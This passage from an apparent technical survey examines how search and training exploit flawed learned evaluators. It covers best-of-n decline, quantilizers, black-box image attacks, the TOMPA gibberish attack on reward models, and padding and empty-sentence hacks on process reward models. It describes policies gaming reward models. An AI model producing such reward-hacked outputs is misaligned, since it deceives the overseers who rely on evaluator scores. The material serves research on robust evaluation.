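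Independent bell-curve noise in the scores cannot explain these curves, because quality would then keep rising with the score, as in the first worked example. Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mainly from outputs unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. The error would then depend on quality, which would produce a decline even with light-tailed errors. This explanation seems likelier than enormous errors because the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed, although the two groups examined different models.

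The experiment used a large reward model as a substitute for people. It therefore shows how an evaluator departs from the model that labelled its data, but does not capture any mismatch between those labels and what people want.

Reddy and Karmakar avoided this problem by using short computer programs, which they could run to measure true quality. In their small test, they trained a simple evaluator to score programs from counts of the commands in them, and then ran best-of-n. The average share of test cases that the chosen program passed started at 0.08, peaked near 512 draws, and fell to 0.10 by 2,048 draws. Choosing by running the programs reached 0.83. In a larger test, with about ten billion possible programs, quality levelled off and did not fall in up to 4,096 draws, so even a crude evaluator does not always cause a decline.

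They also found that correlation predicts little outside the bell-curve case. With 4,096 draws, an evaluator with a correlation of about 0.50 achieved 32% of what running the programs would have achieved. With 32 draws, language-model judges with a correlation of about 0.12 achieved 74%. The numbers of draws differ too much for a direct comparison, but the judges evidently ranked the best candidates well despite their weak overall correlation.

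Whether thousands of draws help or harm can depend on the evaluator. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) ran best-of-n with 8,192 draws on problems with known answers, using reward models of several sizes. With a small language model, Phi-3-Mini, and the smallest reward model, accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell 5.6% below what the language model achieved without search. With the largest reward model, it rose by 13.1%. On harder mathematics problems, one of the reward models raised accuracy by 41.7%.

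Khalaf and colleagues list four possible shapes for the curve of true quality as test-time search increases: it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They present a theorem that for best-of-n the curve changes direction at most once, whatever the relation between score and quality. The theorem needs the further assumption that quality changes direction at most once as the score increases. Suppose that the outputs between the 50th and 99th percentiles by score are good, that the top 0.01% are also good, and that all others are worthless. Best-of-n then returns a good output 49% of the time with one draw, 90% with 10, about 10% with 1,000 and nearly always with 100,000, so the curve changes direction twice. A developer who assumes a single peak may therefore look for it in the wrong place.

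### Errors that training exploits and errors it does not

Some evaluator errors do no harm. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) tested which ones by using deliberately flawed evaluators to train models, rather than for test-time search. The models had to explain why an access-control program, which decides whether an AI agent may use a tool, had allowed or blocked a request. Each request had ten features, such as the tool and the user's role, and an explanation had to cite the ones that determined the decision. Because there were only 124,416 possible requests, a program could work out exactly which features mattered and score every explanation correctly.

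Before training, the model's true score was 0.731. The table shows its true score after 150 steps, with two values where there were two runs. It also shows each evaluator's ranking error, which is the chance that the evaluator scores the worse of two explanations higher, with ties counting as half.

| Evaluator | Ranking error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
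| Ignores irrelevant features in the citation | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Rewards only finding the relevant features | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Checks only the stated decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Random errors in reading 5% of features | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Random errors in reading 30% of features | 0.308 | 0.641 |
| Cannot tell some related features apart | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Uses access rules with one rule missing | 0.023–0.042 | 0.875, 0.840 |
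| Language model reads the citations | 0.090 (on the training tasks) | 0.865 |

The model learned to exploit the two evaluators that did not penalize irrelevant citations. It cited seven or eight features when three might have determined the decision. In the first of these runs, the evaluator's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667.

The evaluator that checked only the stated decision failed because it gave nearly every explanation full marks. The model therefore learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. Heavy random error did about as much damage as padding because it hid much of the useful feedback, though the model found no trick to exploit. Evaluators that gave wrong scores but mostly ranked explanations correctly did little or no harm.

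At the same level of ranking error, evaluators that tended to overrate explanations did 2.3 times as much damage as those that tended to underrate them. When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with other software and models, overrating again did more damage, but the size of the damage changed. Ignoring irrelevant citations caused a loss of about 0.22 points in the original runs and between 0.02 and 0.10 in the later ones. All the models were small, with at most about 4 billion parameters, and several results come from a single run.

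Some of this should carry over to best-of-n, which uses only the ranking. If an evaluator's scores were wrong but in the right order, best-of-n would pick the same winner as with a perfect evaluator, and if every candidate got full marks, it would pick at random. Padding is less certain to carry over, because best-of-n could pick a padded explanation only if the model already writes them.

### Limiting the search

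Several remedies limit how strongly the agent selects for a high score without changing the evaluator, so they are useful even when a developer cannot repair it. Each limits, in a different way, how much selection can raise the probability of an overrated output.

The simplest remedy is to stop the search early. Best-of-n makes any output at most n times as likely, so the average squared error among the winners is at most n times the average among ordinary outputs. If the evaluator's typical error is ε, the typical error among the winners is at most ε√n. With a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, this bound is 0.5 for 25 draws. For 100 draws it is 1, the largest possible error, so it guarantees nothing. This is the worst case, and most evaluators will do much better, but Huang and colleagues prove that on some tasks the loss does grow about this fast.

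Stopping early requires the developer to know roughly where true quality peaks. Finding the peak takes a sample of outputs with known true quality, and the peak can differ from one task to the next. Stopping early also means the agent misses good answers that a longer search would have found. Penalizing drift during training has much the same effect. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, true quality depended only on how far the policy had moved, regardless of the penalty's strength, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

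Khalaf and colleagues propose hedging instead. Their agent draws n candidates and picks one with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). When λ is zero, every candidate is equally likely, and when λ is very large, the method becomes best-of-n. Using raw scores would not help much in the worked example, because with 1,000 draws and λ at 1, the agent would still pick a single flawed output scoring 10 about 93% of the time. The procedure for choosing λ therefore converts scores to percentiles first, so that no score can be far above the rest.

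In one test, Khalaf and colleagues used an evaluator that was perfect except among its top 5% of scores, where a higher score meant lower quality. With about 50 or more draws, hedging gave about 10% higher true quality than best-of-n. Hedging, like stopping early, requires some outputs with known true quality, in this case to set λ. With some of the trained reward models, the best setting ignored the score altogether.

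Huang and colleagues use a pessimistic rule for cases where high scores may be wrong. The agent sets a cut-off and raises each output's probability in proportion to how far its score exceeds that cut-off. A parameter β limits this increase, and the limit doesn't grow with the number of draws, whereas in best-of-n it does. As a result, more computation cannot push expected quality below a guaranteed level.

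The best β depends on the evaluator's error and on how often the model writes good answers, and the developer usually knows neither. Reaching the best possible guarantee also takes more draws than a well-tuned best-of-n. In the experiments with Phi-3-Mini on grade-school mathematics, the pessimistic rule gained 0.9% with the weakest reward model, where best-of-n lost 5.6%. With the strongest, it gained 12.4%, slightly less than best-of-n. Many of the differences across tasks were too small to be statistically reliable. The comparison also favored the pessimistic rule, because Huang and colleagues used the best β for each case but kept best-of-n at 8,192 draws.

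A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in *Quantilizers* (2016), picks at random from the highest-scoring fraction q of the proposal distribution. With q at 1%, an agent might draw 1,000 outputs and pick randomly among the ten with the highest scores. In the worked example, about one of those ten would be flawed, so expected true quality is about 1.0, compared with −0.67 for taking the highest score. Drawing more outputs at the same q would not lower expected quality. But q still has to be set correctly. At 0.1%, the agent would choose almost exclusively from the flawed outputs, and expected quality would be close to −2.

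A quantilizer makes no output more than 1/q times as likely as it is in ordinary sampling from the model, so its expected harm is at most 1/q times that of an ordinary sample, however wrong the scores are. The same limit keeps it from reliably choosing the best answers, even when the evaluator scores them correctly. If an agent uses the selected outputs as the starting point for another round of search, the limits for each round multiply. The guarantee is also useful only if the model's ordinary outputs do little harm on average, including the rare ones. If one output in a million would cause a loss of a million dollars, an ordinary sample has an expected loss of $1, and a quantilizer with q at 1% could raise that to up to $100.

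## Whether search needs gradients

One objection to the analogy is that attacks on classifiers work because they follow gradients. An attacker can use the gradient to find which way to change every pixel at once. An agent that compares written answers gets only one score per answer, and it can't take small steps, because it can replace a word but can't adjust it slightly. If the objection is right, an agent's search should affect a learned evaluator little more than random noise affects an image classifier.

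### Image attacks that see only scores

Random noise fools image classifiers far less often than adversarial changes of the same size. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, a 2023 paper, compared them on two networks that label ImageNet photographs. Small adversarial changes fooled each network on more than 93% of images. Random changes of the same size, or even five times as large, caused virtually no errors. At ten times the size, neither network misclassified more than 2.5% of images even once in 2,000 random draws.

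Query attacks have no access to derivatives either, yet they succeed almost every time. The table gives results for two of them, both of which could change each pixel value by at most 5% of the brightness range. The attacks in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* had the harder task because they had to produce one particular wrong label, chosen at random.

| Search | What the attacker sees | Goal | Success | Queries per image |
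|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, ten times the adversarial size | Nothing | Any wrong label | At most 2.5% | 2,000 |
| *Square Attack*, three networks | Scores | Any wrong label | 99.7% to 100% | 31 to 197 on average |
| *Limited Queries and Information* | Scores | A chosen wrong label | 99.2% | 11,550 (median) |
| Same paper | The top label and its score | A chosen wrong label | 93.6% | 49,624 (median) |
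| Same paper | The top label only | A chosen wrong label | 90% | 2.7 million (median) |

The last attack cannot read the classifier's scores, so it computes a substitute. It adds small random changes to the current image many times and counts how often the classifier ranks the target label first. The higher the count, the better the image is rated. This works, but it needs over 200 times as many queries as reading the scores directly.

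Some of Square Attack's speed comes from good initial guesses rather than feedback. The attack starts by adding thin vertical stripes to the image, because its designers had found that networks of this kind are especially sensitive to them. On one of the three networks, the median number of queries was one, so the stripes alone were enough in at least half of the successful attacks. Random noise is therefore a poor stand-in for a search over well-chosen candidates, even if that search doesn't use scores until the end.

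Other gradient-free methods work too. *Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies* (Qiu, Custode and Iacca, 2021) tested three evolutionary methods on image classifiers, and all three fooled the networks in most cases. Attacks that use only a network's scores can even work better than gradient attacks when the network's gradients are uninformative, which makes it look robust to gradient attacks. On one such network for handwritten digits, a gradient attack with 100 restarts left 36.0% of the digits correctly labelled, while a single run of *Square Attack* left 2.4%.

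### How scores reveal a direction

The method in *Limited Queries and Information* estimates the gradient from scores alone. The attacker picks a random direction u in the space of pixel values and queries the classifier twice, once after a small step of size σ along u and once after the same step backwards. The difference between the two scores, divided by 2σ, is approximately u·g, where g is the gradient that the attacker can't see. The attacker multiplies u by this number, repeats this for n random directions, and averages the results. The average approaches g as n grows, because the parts of each u that are perpendicular to g cancel out.

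They cancel slowly when there are many inputs. With d inputs, the estimate has an error in each of d coordinates. Each error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but the combined error is about √(d/n) times as long as g. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is then about √(n/(n+d)). A small step along the estimate achieves this same fraction of the gain from an equally long step along the true gradient.

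For a photograph with 150,528 pixel values, 50 pairs of queries give a gradient estimate whose cosine with the true gradient is 0.018, so a step along it achieves about 2% of the possible gain. Reaching 10% takes about 1,520 pairs, and reaching 50% takes about 50,000. Doubling the number of input values doubles the number of queries needed for the same accuracy.

A step that achieves 2% of the possible gain is still useful, because a random direction typically changes the score by only about 0.26% of the possible gain and is as likely to lower it as to raise it. The attacker can also take further steps, each starting from the point the last one reached. An attack can therefore succeed with far fewer queries than the image has pixel values, which is too few to work out the gradient at even one point.

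Prior knowledge further reduces the number of queries an attack needs. *Prior Convictions* (2018) proves that a standard estimate of this kind is optimal in a certain sense for an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient in advance. But attackers usually know that the gradient changes little from one step to the next and that it reflects the structure of images. Using both facts improved success rates and query counts by a factor of two to six. *Square Attack* shows the same effect without estimating a gradient. On one network, changing scattered pixels at random took 401 queries on average, while changing a square block of pixels together, with the same shift across each color channel, took 73.

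So the objection is wrong about image classifiers. However, the estimate above depends on small steps, and text can't be changed in small steps. The probability that a language model writes a given piece of text does change smoothly. *Limited Queries and Information* derives its estimate from a general formula that covers this case: draw samples from a distribution, weight each one by its score, and shift the distribution toward the samples that scored well. For images, the distribution is a cloud of noise around the current picture. If the distribution is a language model instead, the method amounts to reinforcement learning on the score.

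### Training a model on the score alone

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used this approach to attack reward models in *Beyond Semantic Manipulation*, with a method they call TOMPA. They trained a policy, a language model with about 8 billion parameters, to raise the score that a frozen reward model gave its responses. The policy received only that score and had no access to the reward model's weights or gradients.

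In each update, the policy generated eight responses to each of 64 requests, and the reward model scored each one. The training algorithm compared each score with the average of its group of eight, then changed the policy's weights to make the above-average responses more likely. This uses derivatives only of the policy, which is the attacker's own model, and any attacker who trains a model has those derivatives.

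The experiment also removed the requirement to write language. A language model handles text as numbered tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Normally, a program converts the policy's token numbers into text and then into the reward model's token numbers. Zhang and colleagues skipped this step and fed the policy's numbers straight into the reward model. In some runs the two models had different vocabularies, so the same number stood for different tokens in each. In others, a fixed random shuffle of the numbers had the same effect. A sensible sentence from the policy would therefore reach the reward model as nonsense. The training objective penalizes the policy for drifting from the original model, but this penalty doesn't make the reward model's input readable.

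They tested the trained policies on 100 new requests, with eight responses per request. For comparison, they also scored reference answers from GPT-5 and sequences of 2,048 random tokens. The table shows the percentage of responses that scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same request.

| Responses | Mean score, Llama-based reward model | Mean score, Qwen-based reward model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reference answers | +17.48 | +8.12 |
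| Random tokens | −3.42 (0%) | −7.94 (1.0%) |
| Trained policies, two runs each | +33.64 (97.6%) and +43.78 (100%) | +16.86 (97.9%) and +14.81 (92.9%) |

The high-scoring responses were gibberish made up of repeated scraps of several languages, pieces of program code and tokens that never occur in ordinary text. The Llama-based reward model ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of how well reward models pick the better response, but even in the less successful of the two runs it scored this gibberish about 16 points above GPT-5's answers. Under the usual formula for converting scores to preferences, a 16-point lead means that all but about one person in ten million would prefer the gibberish.

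Nearly all the random-token sequences scored badly, which rules out the explanation that the reward model overrates anything unfamiliar. The overrated sequences were rare, and the policy had to find them. Picking the best of eight random sequences raised the average score on the Llama-based model by only about one point, to −2.33. The trained policy began at about −17, worse than random tokens, and improved slowly for the first 500 updates before its scores rose steeply.

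This experiment is very direct evidence that an attacker doesn't need the evaluator's gradient. It is much weaker evidence about test-time search. The experiment used about 800,000 scores (ten passes through 10,000 requests, with eight responses to each), far more than a single search uses. An ordinary agent also gives its evaluator text written by its model, which would almost never produce sequences like these. The experiment supports the premise that a search guided by feedback can find what sampling misses, but in a setting where the search didn't have to produce readable text.

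Gradient attacks are sometimes the less effective way to exploit language evaluators. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) reports that a gradient attack failed to raise one process reward model's scores, whereas policies trained only on process rewards reached scores above 0.9 with fewer than 4% of their answers correct.

### Feedback and good guesses at test time

Training uses the evaluator's scores to update the policy's weights. A test-time search can instead edit a draft and keep only the changes that raise the score, so each new edit builds on the earlier ones. Best-of-n uses the scores only to choose among finished samples, so they don't affect what it generates.

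In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) ran a search of this kind against frozen process reward models. They took correct solutions to grade-school mathematics problems and looked for edits that made the answer wrong but raised the score. The search used five types of edit, each in five amounts. Examples include adding needless verification steps and stating the conclusion in authoritative mathematical language. In each round, the search picked a successful earlier edit, changed its type or amount, and scored the result. It kept the best edit found for each of the 25 combinations, so that one strong edit wouldn't displace all the others.

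Padding with verification steps produced 44 wrong solutions that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a widely used process reward model, scored higher than the correct ones they came from. The largest gain was 0.294 on a scale from 0 to 1. For these results, Shihab and Afrin scored each solution by averaging its step scores. When they used the lowest step score instead, they found only one wrong solution that scored higher than its correct original.

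Appending steps can raise a solution's average score but not its minimum, because the original steps are still there. For example, if a solution has five steps with an average score of 0.70 and the search appends five harmless sentences that each score 0.98, the average rises to 0.84, even if one of the original steps is plainly wrong. Rewriting the wrong step can raise the minimum, though, so the minimum rule blocks padding but not every attack. With a different process reward model, the search raised scores by at most 0.005 under either rule, which is too little to matter much in practice.

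This counts as test-time search because no model's weights changed while it ran. But the researchers built it to find failures. It kept only edits that led to wrong answers, and its five types of edit were guesses about what a process reward model might overrate. An agent trying to solve the problem would have no reason to discard correct solutions, and many of its edits would improve the answer.

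The quality of the guesses matters as much as the feedback. Suppose one in 1,000 random edits raises the score, but one in ten of a language model's suggested edits does. An improvement then takes ten attempts on average instead of 1,000. Agents already have this advantage, because the model that writes the drafts also proposes the edits. It can suggest edits that make a draft look more like a good answer, and also edits that tend to impress a reader. A written critique helps more than a bare score because it can identify which part of the draft lost points.

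A language model proposes mostly fluent text, which makes the gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found harder for a search to reach. Real improvements become easier to reach, but so does persuasive padding that the evaluator overrates. Which of these the search finds first depends on the evaluator's mistakes and on what the model tends to write.

### Counting the difference in nats

The KL divergence, the measure of selection pressure from the previous section, shows how much more a search can do when it works on one part at a time. To derive the formula for best-of-n, we can rank all the outputs the model could write by score. An output's rank is the fraction of the model's draws that score no higher than it does. A single draw's rank is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its probability density is 1. The best of n draws has a rank below a given value u only if all n draws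 do, which happens with probability uⁿ. The density of the best draw's rank is the derivative of this, n·uⁿ⁻¹.

Selection therefore makes an output of rank u n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winners, or log n + (n−1) times the average of log u. For the best of n draws, log u averages −1/n. The result is

KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

With 16 draws, this gives 1.835 nats. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound. Many earlier papers had assumed it was always exact. The derivation treats u as continuous, but a model can write the same output twice, and a repeated output adds no new choice. The formula is very accurate when repeats are rare. If no output has a probability above one in a million, it is off by less than 0.0005 nats at 16 draws.

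Now suppose that an output has 20 independent parts, and that its score is the sum of the scores of the parts. An agent writes 16 versions of each part and keeps the best one. This takes 320 evaluations of parts, and the amount of text is the same as in 16 complete outputs. Because the parts are independent, their KL divergences add up:

20 × 1.835 ≈ 36.7 nats.

Reaching 36.7 nats by drawing whole outputs in parallel would take about 2 × 10¹⁶ draws, because log n − 1 would have to equal 36.7. Best-of-16, which writes as much text as the search that reached 36.7 nats, gives 1.8 nats.

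The agent doesn't need separate scores for the parts. It can write one complete draft, try 15 replacements for the first part with the rest fixed, and keep the version with the highest total. Doing this for all 20 parts requires scoring 301 complete drafts and leads to the same selection. Drawing 301 independent drafts and keeping the best would give 4.7 nats. Feedback can replace a gradient here because the agent can use the scores to find the best version of each part.

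For example, suppose an output has 20 parts and a small flaw in the evaluator adds one undeserved point for each part that contains a needless claim to have checked the work. Suppose also that nothing else affects the score and that the model writes such a claim in one part out of ten. An ordinary output then contains two of these claims on average, and the best of 16 complete outputs contains about 4.6. Choosing the best of 16 versions of each part gives an average of about 16.3. Without any search, only about one output in 10²⁰ would contain the claim in all 20 parts, but choosing part by part produces such an output about 1.7% of the time.

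If the scores of the parts follow a bell curve, parallel sampling would need about 4 × 10¹⁴ complete outputs to match the expected total score. That is about a sixtieth of the number needed to match the KL divergence, but still more than any agent could draw. The KL divergence measures how far a search moves the outputs, not whether they get better or worse. With an accurate evaluator, the same search, using 301 scores, would find an excellent answer that parallel sampling would never reach.

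### When real searches fall short

Few tasks divide as neatly as the example. Beirami and colleagues also extend their bound to agents that write an answer in blocks and pick the best of several candidates for each block. They report that in practice this generally allows similar trade-offs between score and KL divergence with about a tenth as many candidates. That reduction is useful but far smaller than the one in the example, from 2 × 10¹⁶ to 320.

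The parts of a real answer depend on each other. The best opening for a proof may not lead to the best ending, and an agent that rewrites the third step may have to discard everything after it. Selecting block by block can still move the output many nats in total from what the model would ordinarily write, but much of that movement is wasted if the scores of early blocks are only weakly related to the final score.

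Zhang and colleagues truncated their gibberish responses and scored the shortened versions. Below 1,024 tokens, the scores were low or negative. On the Llama-based reward model, one of the sequences scored about +7 at 1,792 tokens and over +30 at the full length of 2,048. A beam search that compared unfinished responses would probably have dropped these sequences long before their scores rose. Training could find them because the reward model scored only complete responses.

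An agent can also run out of different outputs to try. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model with two equally likely outputs. However many times the agent draws, selection can at most double the probability of the better one, which is 0.69 nats. If each of the 20 parts had only two such versions, unlimited draws would give at most 13.9 nats in total. About 3 million parallel draws could match that if complete outputs rarely repeated. Language models often write nearly the same thing several times, so 16 drafts of a paragraph may offer only three or four real choices.

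A search that keeps only the edits that raise the score can also get stuck. If an improvement requires two changes, and either one alone lowers the score, the agent will reject both. A minimum rule causes a milder problem, because the agent sees only the lowest step score. Improving any other step leaves that score unchanged, so the agent can't tell which of those edits helped. Tree search and evolutionary search avoid this by keeping several candidates, including some that don't look best, but they need more evaluations.

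## Searching over whole outputs instead of perturbing a given input

An agent's output is the evaluator's input, so an agent that submits fifty drafts to a reward model is in the same position as an attacker who submits fifty altered photographs to a classifier. They differ in the allowed set, meaning the inputs that the searcher may submit. An agent doesn't have to stay near a given starting point, and some of its changes will really improve the output.

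### Allowed sets

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) sorts attacks by the set of inputs the attacker may use, from most to least restricted.

| Allowed set | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input with changes that no person could detect | They found no convincing real case |
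| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input with any changes that keep its content | A pirated boxing match, cropped to get past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks real to a person | A disguise that fools a face-recognition camera while guards watch |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a required content | Spam that still delivers its advertisement |
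| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A thief's attempt to unlock a stolen phone that checks faces |

Nearly every surveyed paper on defenses used a version of the tightest set, in which the attacker receives a random test image and may change it by at most ε. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) calls this a toy game, which researchers like because it gives them correct labels for images that nobody has labelled. But ε is only a rough measure of what people notice, because shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see but usually counts as a large change. According to *SoK* (2024), which restates the five sets, research has since begun to cover non-suspicious and content-constrained inputs.

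An agent's search is close to the unconstrained case if the output is only scored by the evaluator, and close to the non-suspicious case if a person also reads it. Even iterative refinement, which starts from a draft, can replace every sentence in that draft after enough rounds.

### What changes when the search is free

A free search gives the evaluator far more opportunities to be wrong. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, each with 256 possible levels. An attacker who may move each value by at most 8 levels can choose from at most 17 levels per value, and so can reach only about one in 10^3618 of all possible images. A classifier can give absurd results on all the others and still pass the standard test.

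A search over whole outputs can also find real improvements. In an image attack, any new label is a mistake, but when an agent's search raises the score, the output may be better or the evaluator may be overrating it. Suppose an agent samples outputs until one scores above 9. If 1 in 100 outputs is good and scores above 9, and 1 in 10,000 scores above 9 only because the evaluator overrates it, the agent returns an overrated output about 1% of the time. If the two frequencies are swapped, it does so about 99% of the time. An experiment that measures only the score cannot distinguish these cases.

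Certified robustness is much less useful when an agent searches over whole outputs. For some image classifiers, a developer can prove that no change of size ε or less alters the label, which is useful because the label should stay the same. But changing one digit can make a correct solution wrong, so an evaluator whose score never changed under small edits would be a bad one. A useful guarantee would be that the score never exceeds true quality by more than some margin on anything the agent might write. To check this, the developer would need to know the true quality of all those outputs, but developers use learned evaluators because they don't have that information.

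An agent that writes with a language model samples some outputs far more often than others, and most of them resemble the texts its evaluator was trained on. An image attacker, by contrast, can set a pixel to any permitted value with equal ease. Searching over whole outputs may therefore be much less dangerous than the number of allowed outputs suggests.

### Two allowed sets, one evaluator

Tiwari and colleagues attacked three process reward models, using both a narrow and a wide allowed set. Two were Skywork models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and the third was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (Qwen-7B below). The Skywork models estimate how likely a solution is to succeed, so a solution's score is their estimate after the last step. Qwen-7B looks for the first wrong step, so a solution's score is the lowest score of any step.

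In the first tests, a language model edited existing solutions, without any search. Rewording a solution, or making it longer or shorter, changed most scores by less than 0.1. Edits that broke the reasoning had less consistent effects. Changing the numbers in the question, so that the solution no longer matched it, lowered Qwen-7B's score by 0.85 on average and Skywork-7B's by 0.45. Inserting an unfounded assumption lowered them by 0.78 and 0.15. Deleting the question entirely lowered Qwen-7B's score by only 0.07, so its score depended little on what the solution was supposed to solve.

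For the narrow search, Tiwari and colleagues kept flawed solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and added up to 100 tokens to each. They used a gradient attack to find tokens that raised the average score of eight solutions, then tried the same tokens on eight solutions from AIME 2025. The table shows the results with 100 tokens.

| Process reward model | Eight solutions used in the search | Eight new solutions |
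|---|---|---|
| Skywork-1.5B | 0.237 → 0.954 | 0.305 → 0.924 |
| Skywork-7B | 0.287 → 0.346 | 0.320 → 0.377 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.658 → 0.437 | 0.287 → 0.245 |

The attack almost completely defeated the smallest model, barely changed the larger Skywork model's score, and lowered Qwen-7B's score. Tiwari and colleagues attribute Qwen-7B's resistance to the lowest-step rule. That fits Shihab and Afrin's finding that padding rarely works under this rule, although added text could still change how the model scores the flawed step.

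The attack may also have been weak. Gilmer and colleagues warn that if an attacker with more freedom does worse, the search has probably got stuck. This may have happened on Skywork-7B, where an attack with 100 tokens did slightly worse than one with 50. Eight solutions is also a very small sample. Before any attack, Qwen-7B's average was 0.658 on one set of eight and 0.287 on the other.

For the wide search, Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on the AIME 2024 problems, with the process reward model's score as the only reward. The optimization therefore happened during training rather than at test time. With Qwen-7B as the reward model, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps, while accuracy fell to 0%. The trained model answered every problem with the same sentence, saying that it would solve the problem step by step, and then stopped.

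The gradient attack could not have found this output, because all its candidates contained a flawed solution. Training found it by leaving the solution out. A single sentence with no mathematics has no wrong step, so its lowest step score is high. A developer who had seen only the gradient attack would have picked Qwen-7B as the most robust of the three models. Making Qwen-7B more stable under small changes wouldn't have helped, because the sentence arguably contained no error, and the flaw was in treating a lack of errors as a sign of quality.

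A test-time search might run into the same flaw without any training, because language models often open with empty remarks like this one. A beam search that ranks partial solutions by their lowest step score could keep a solution that goes on making such remarks and drop one that attempts the difficult step. Tiwari and colleagues did not test this. Best-of-n over complete answers would be easier to protect, because a program can discard any output without a final answer.

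Training against Skywork-1.5B produced long, elaborate and wrong solutions. The score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%, or roughly one problem out of 30. Tiwari and colleagues then reworded the trained model's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics, and the average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The model had averaged 0.246 before training, so they attribute 43% of the gain to style. The rest of the gain remained after rewording, but it probably doesn't reflect better reasoning, since accuracy was near zero.

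### Images and plans found by free search

Searches that did not start from a given input were exploiting learned models long before language-model agents existed. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, evolved images from scratch, keeping whichever images a classifier labelled most confidently. Within 50 generations, they had images that a digit classifier labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence but that looked nothing like digits to a person.

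When a search evolved images to raise the confidence of a network trained on ImageNet photographs, its success depended on how it generated candidates. When it changed individual pixels, median confidence across the 1,000 classes was only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, though 45 classes reached at least 99%. When it used small programs that draw regular patterns, median confidence reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations, about as high as for natural images. People had already used the same kind of program to breed recognizable pictures by picking the ones they liked, but selection by the classifier mostly produced unrecognizable ones. Some still shared features with their class, such as red stitching for a baseball.

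Planners can exploit a learned model in a similar way. A robot's planner may use a dynamics model, trained on past experience, to predict the result of each sequence of actions, and then choose the sequence with the best predicted result. The dynamics model acts as a learned evaluator. Janner, Du and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* that the resulting plans "often look more like adversarial examples than optimal trajectories".

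In *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (2019), Boney, Di Palo and colleagues used a gradient-based planner to plan an increase in a simulated chemical reactor's production from 100 to 130 kmol per hour. The learned model predicted that the plan would work, but when they carried it out, the pressure exceeded the safety limit. They found no such problem in a simple balancing task. In a simulated running robot, which has more joints to control, planners exploited the model, and a gradient-based planner did so more than a gradient-free one.

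*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured the effect in a test-time search without gradients. In the main experiment, an agent had to get through a door between two rooms. The planner drew 300 action sequences, kept the 30 with the best predicted results, fitted a new distribution to those and drew again, for 30 rounds. The dynamics model stayed frozen. After each round, Tian and colleagues carried out the current plan to see whether it worked.

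The share of successful plans peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted results kept improving. The final plan failed on 52% of the problems that some earlier plan had solved. This over-optimization happened within a single search of 9,000 candidates, without any training.

The effect varied across the 13 combinations of model, task and planner that Tian and colleagues tested. In seven of them, the final plan failed on between 14% and 68% of the problems that the search had already solved, and in the other six it failed on at most 8%. The two-room task may also overstate the effect, because some position labels in the model's training data disagreed with the images. A version they fine-tuned on corrected labels succeeded 82% of the time. Plans are also easier to search over than text, because actions are numbers that a planner can adjust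 slightly.

### Proteins that worked only in the model

Protein designers can physically test what a free search finds. AlphaFold2 is a neural network that predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence and reports its confidence in the prediction. Wicky, Milles and colleagues (2022), in *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies*, searched for sequences that AlphaFold2 would confidently predict to form symmetric assemblies of identical parts. They started from random sequences and changed them step by step, guided by AlphaFold2's confidence and the symmetry of the predicted structure. A search usually settled on a design within a few hundred steps.

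Wicky and colleagues then had bacteria produce 150 of the designs. Almost none dissolved properly, and none of the few that partly did had both the expected size and internal structure. They suspected that the search had found adversarial sequences, which AlphaFold2 rated highly even though the real proteins would not behave as it predicted.

Next, they kept the predicted shapes, discarded the sequences, and used a second network, ProteinMPNN, to generate new sequences for the same shapes. Dauparas, Anishchenko and colleagues had trained ProteinMPNN on known protein structures to predict which sequence fits a given shape (*Robust deep learning based protein sequence design using ProteinMPNN*, 2022).

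| Laboratory result | Original sequences | ProteinMPNN sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Designs tested | 150 | 96 |
| Dissolved well | Almost none | 71 (73 according to Dauparas and colleagues) |
| Median yield of dissolved protein, per liter of culture | 9 mg | 247 mg |
| Size consistent with the design | None with the expected structure as well | 50 |
| Correct number of parts in a more precise measurement | Not reported | At least 21 |

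Wicky and colleagues tried to crystallize 19 of the new designs and solved the structures of seven, all of which closely matched the predictions. So the original search had found good shapes with bad sequences, and AlphaFold2's confidence hadn't distinguished between the two. A different structure predictor did, since it was not confident about most of the original sequences but accepted almost all of the new ones.

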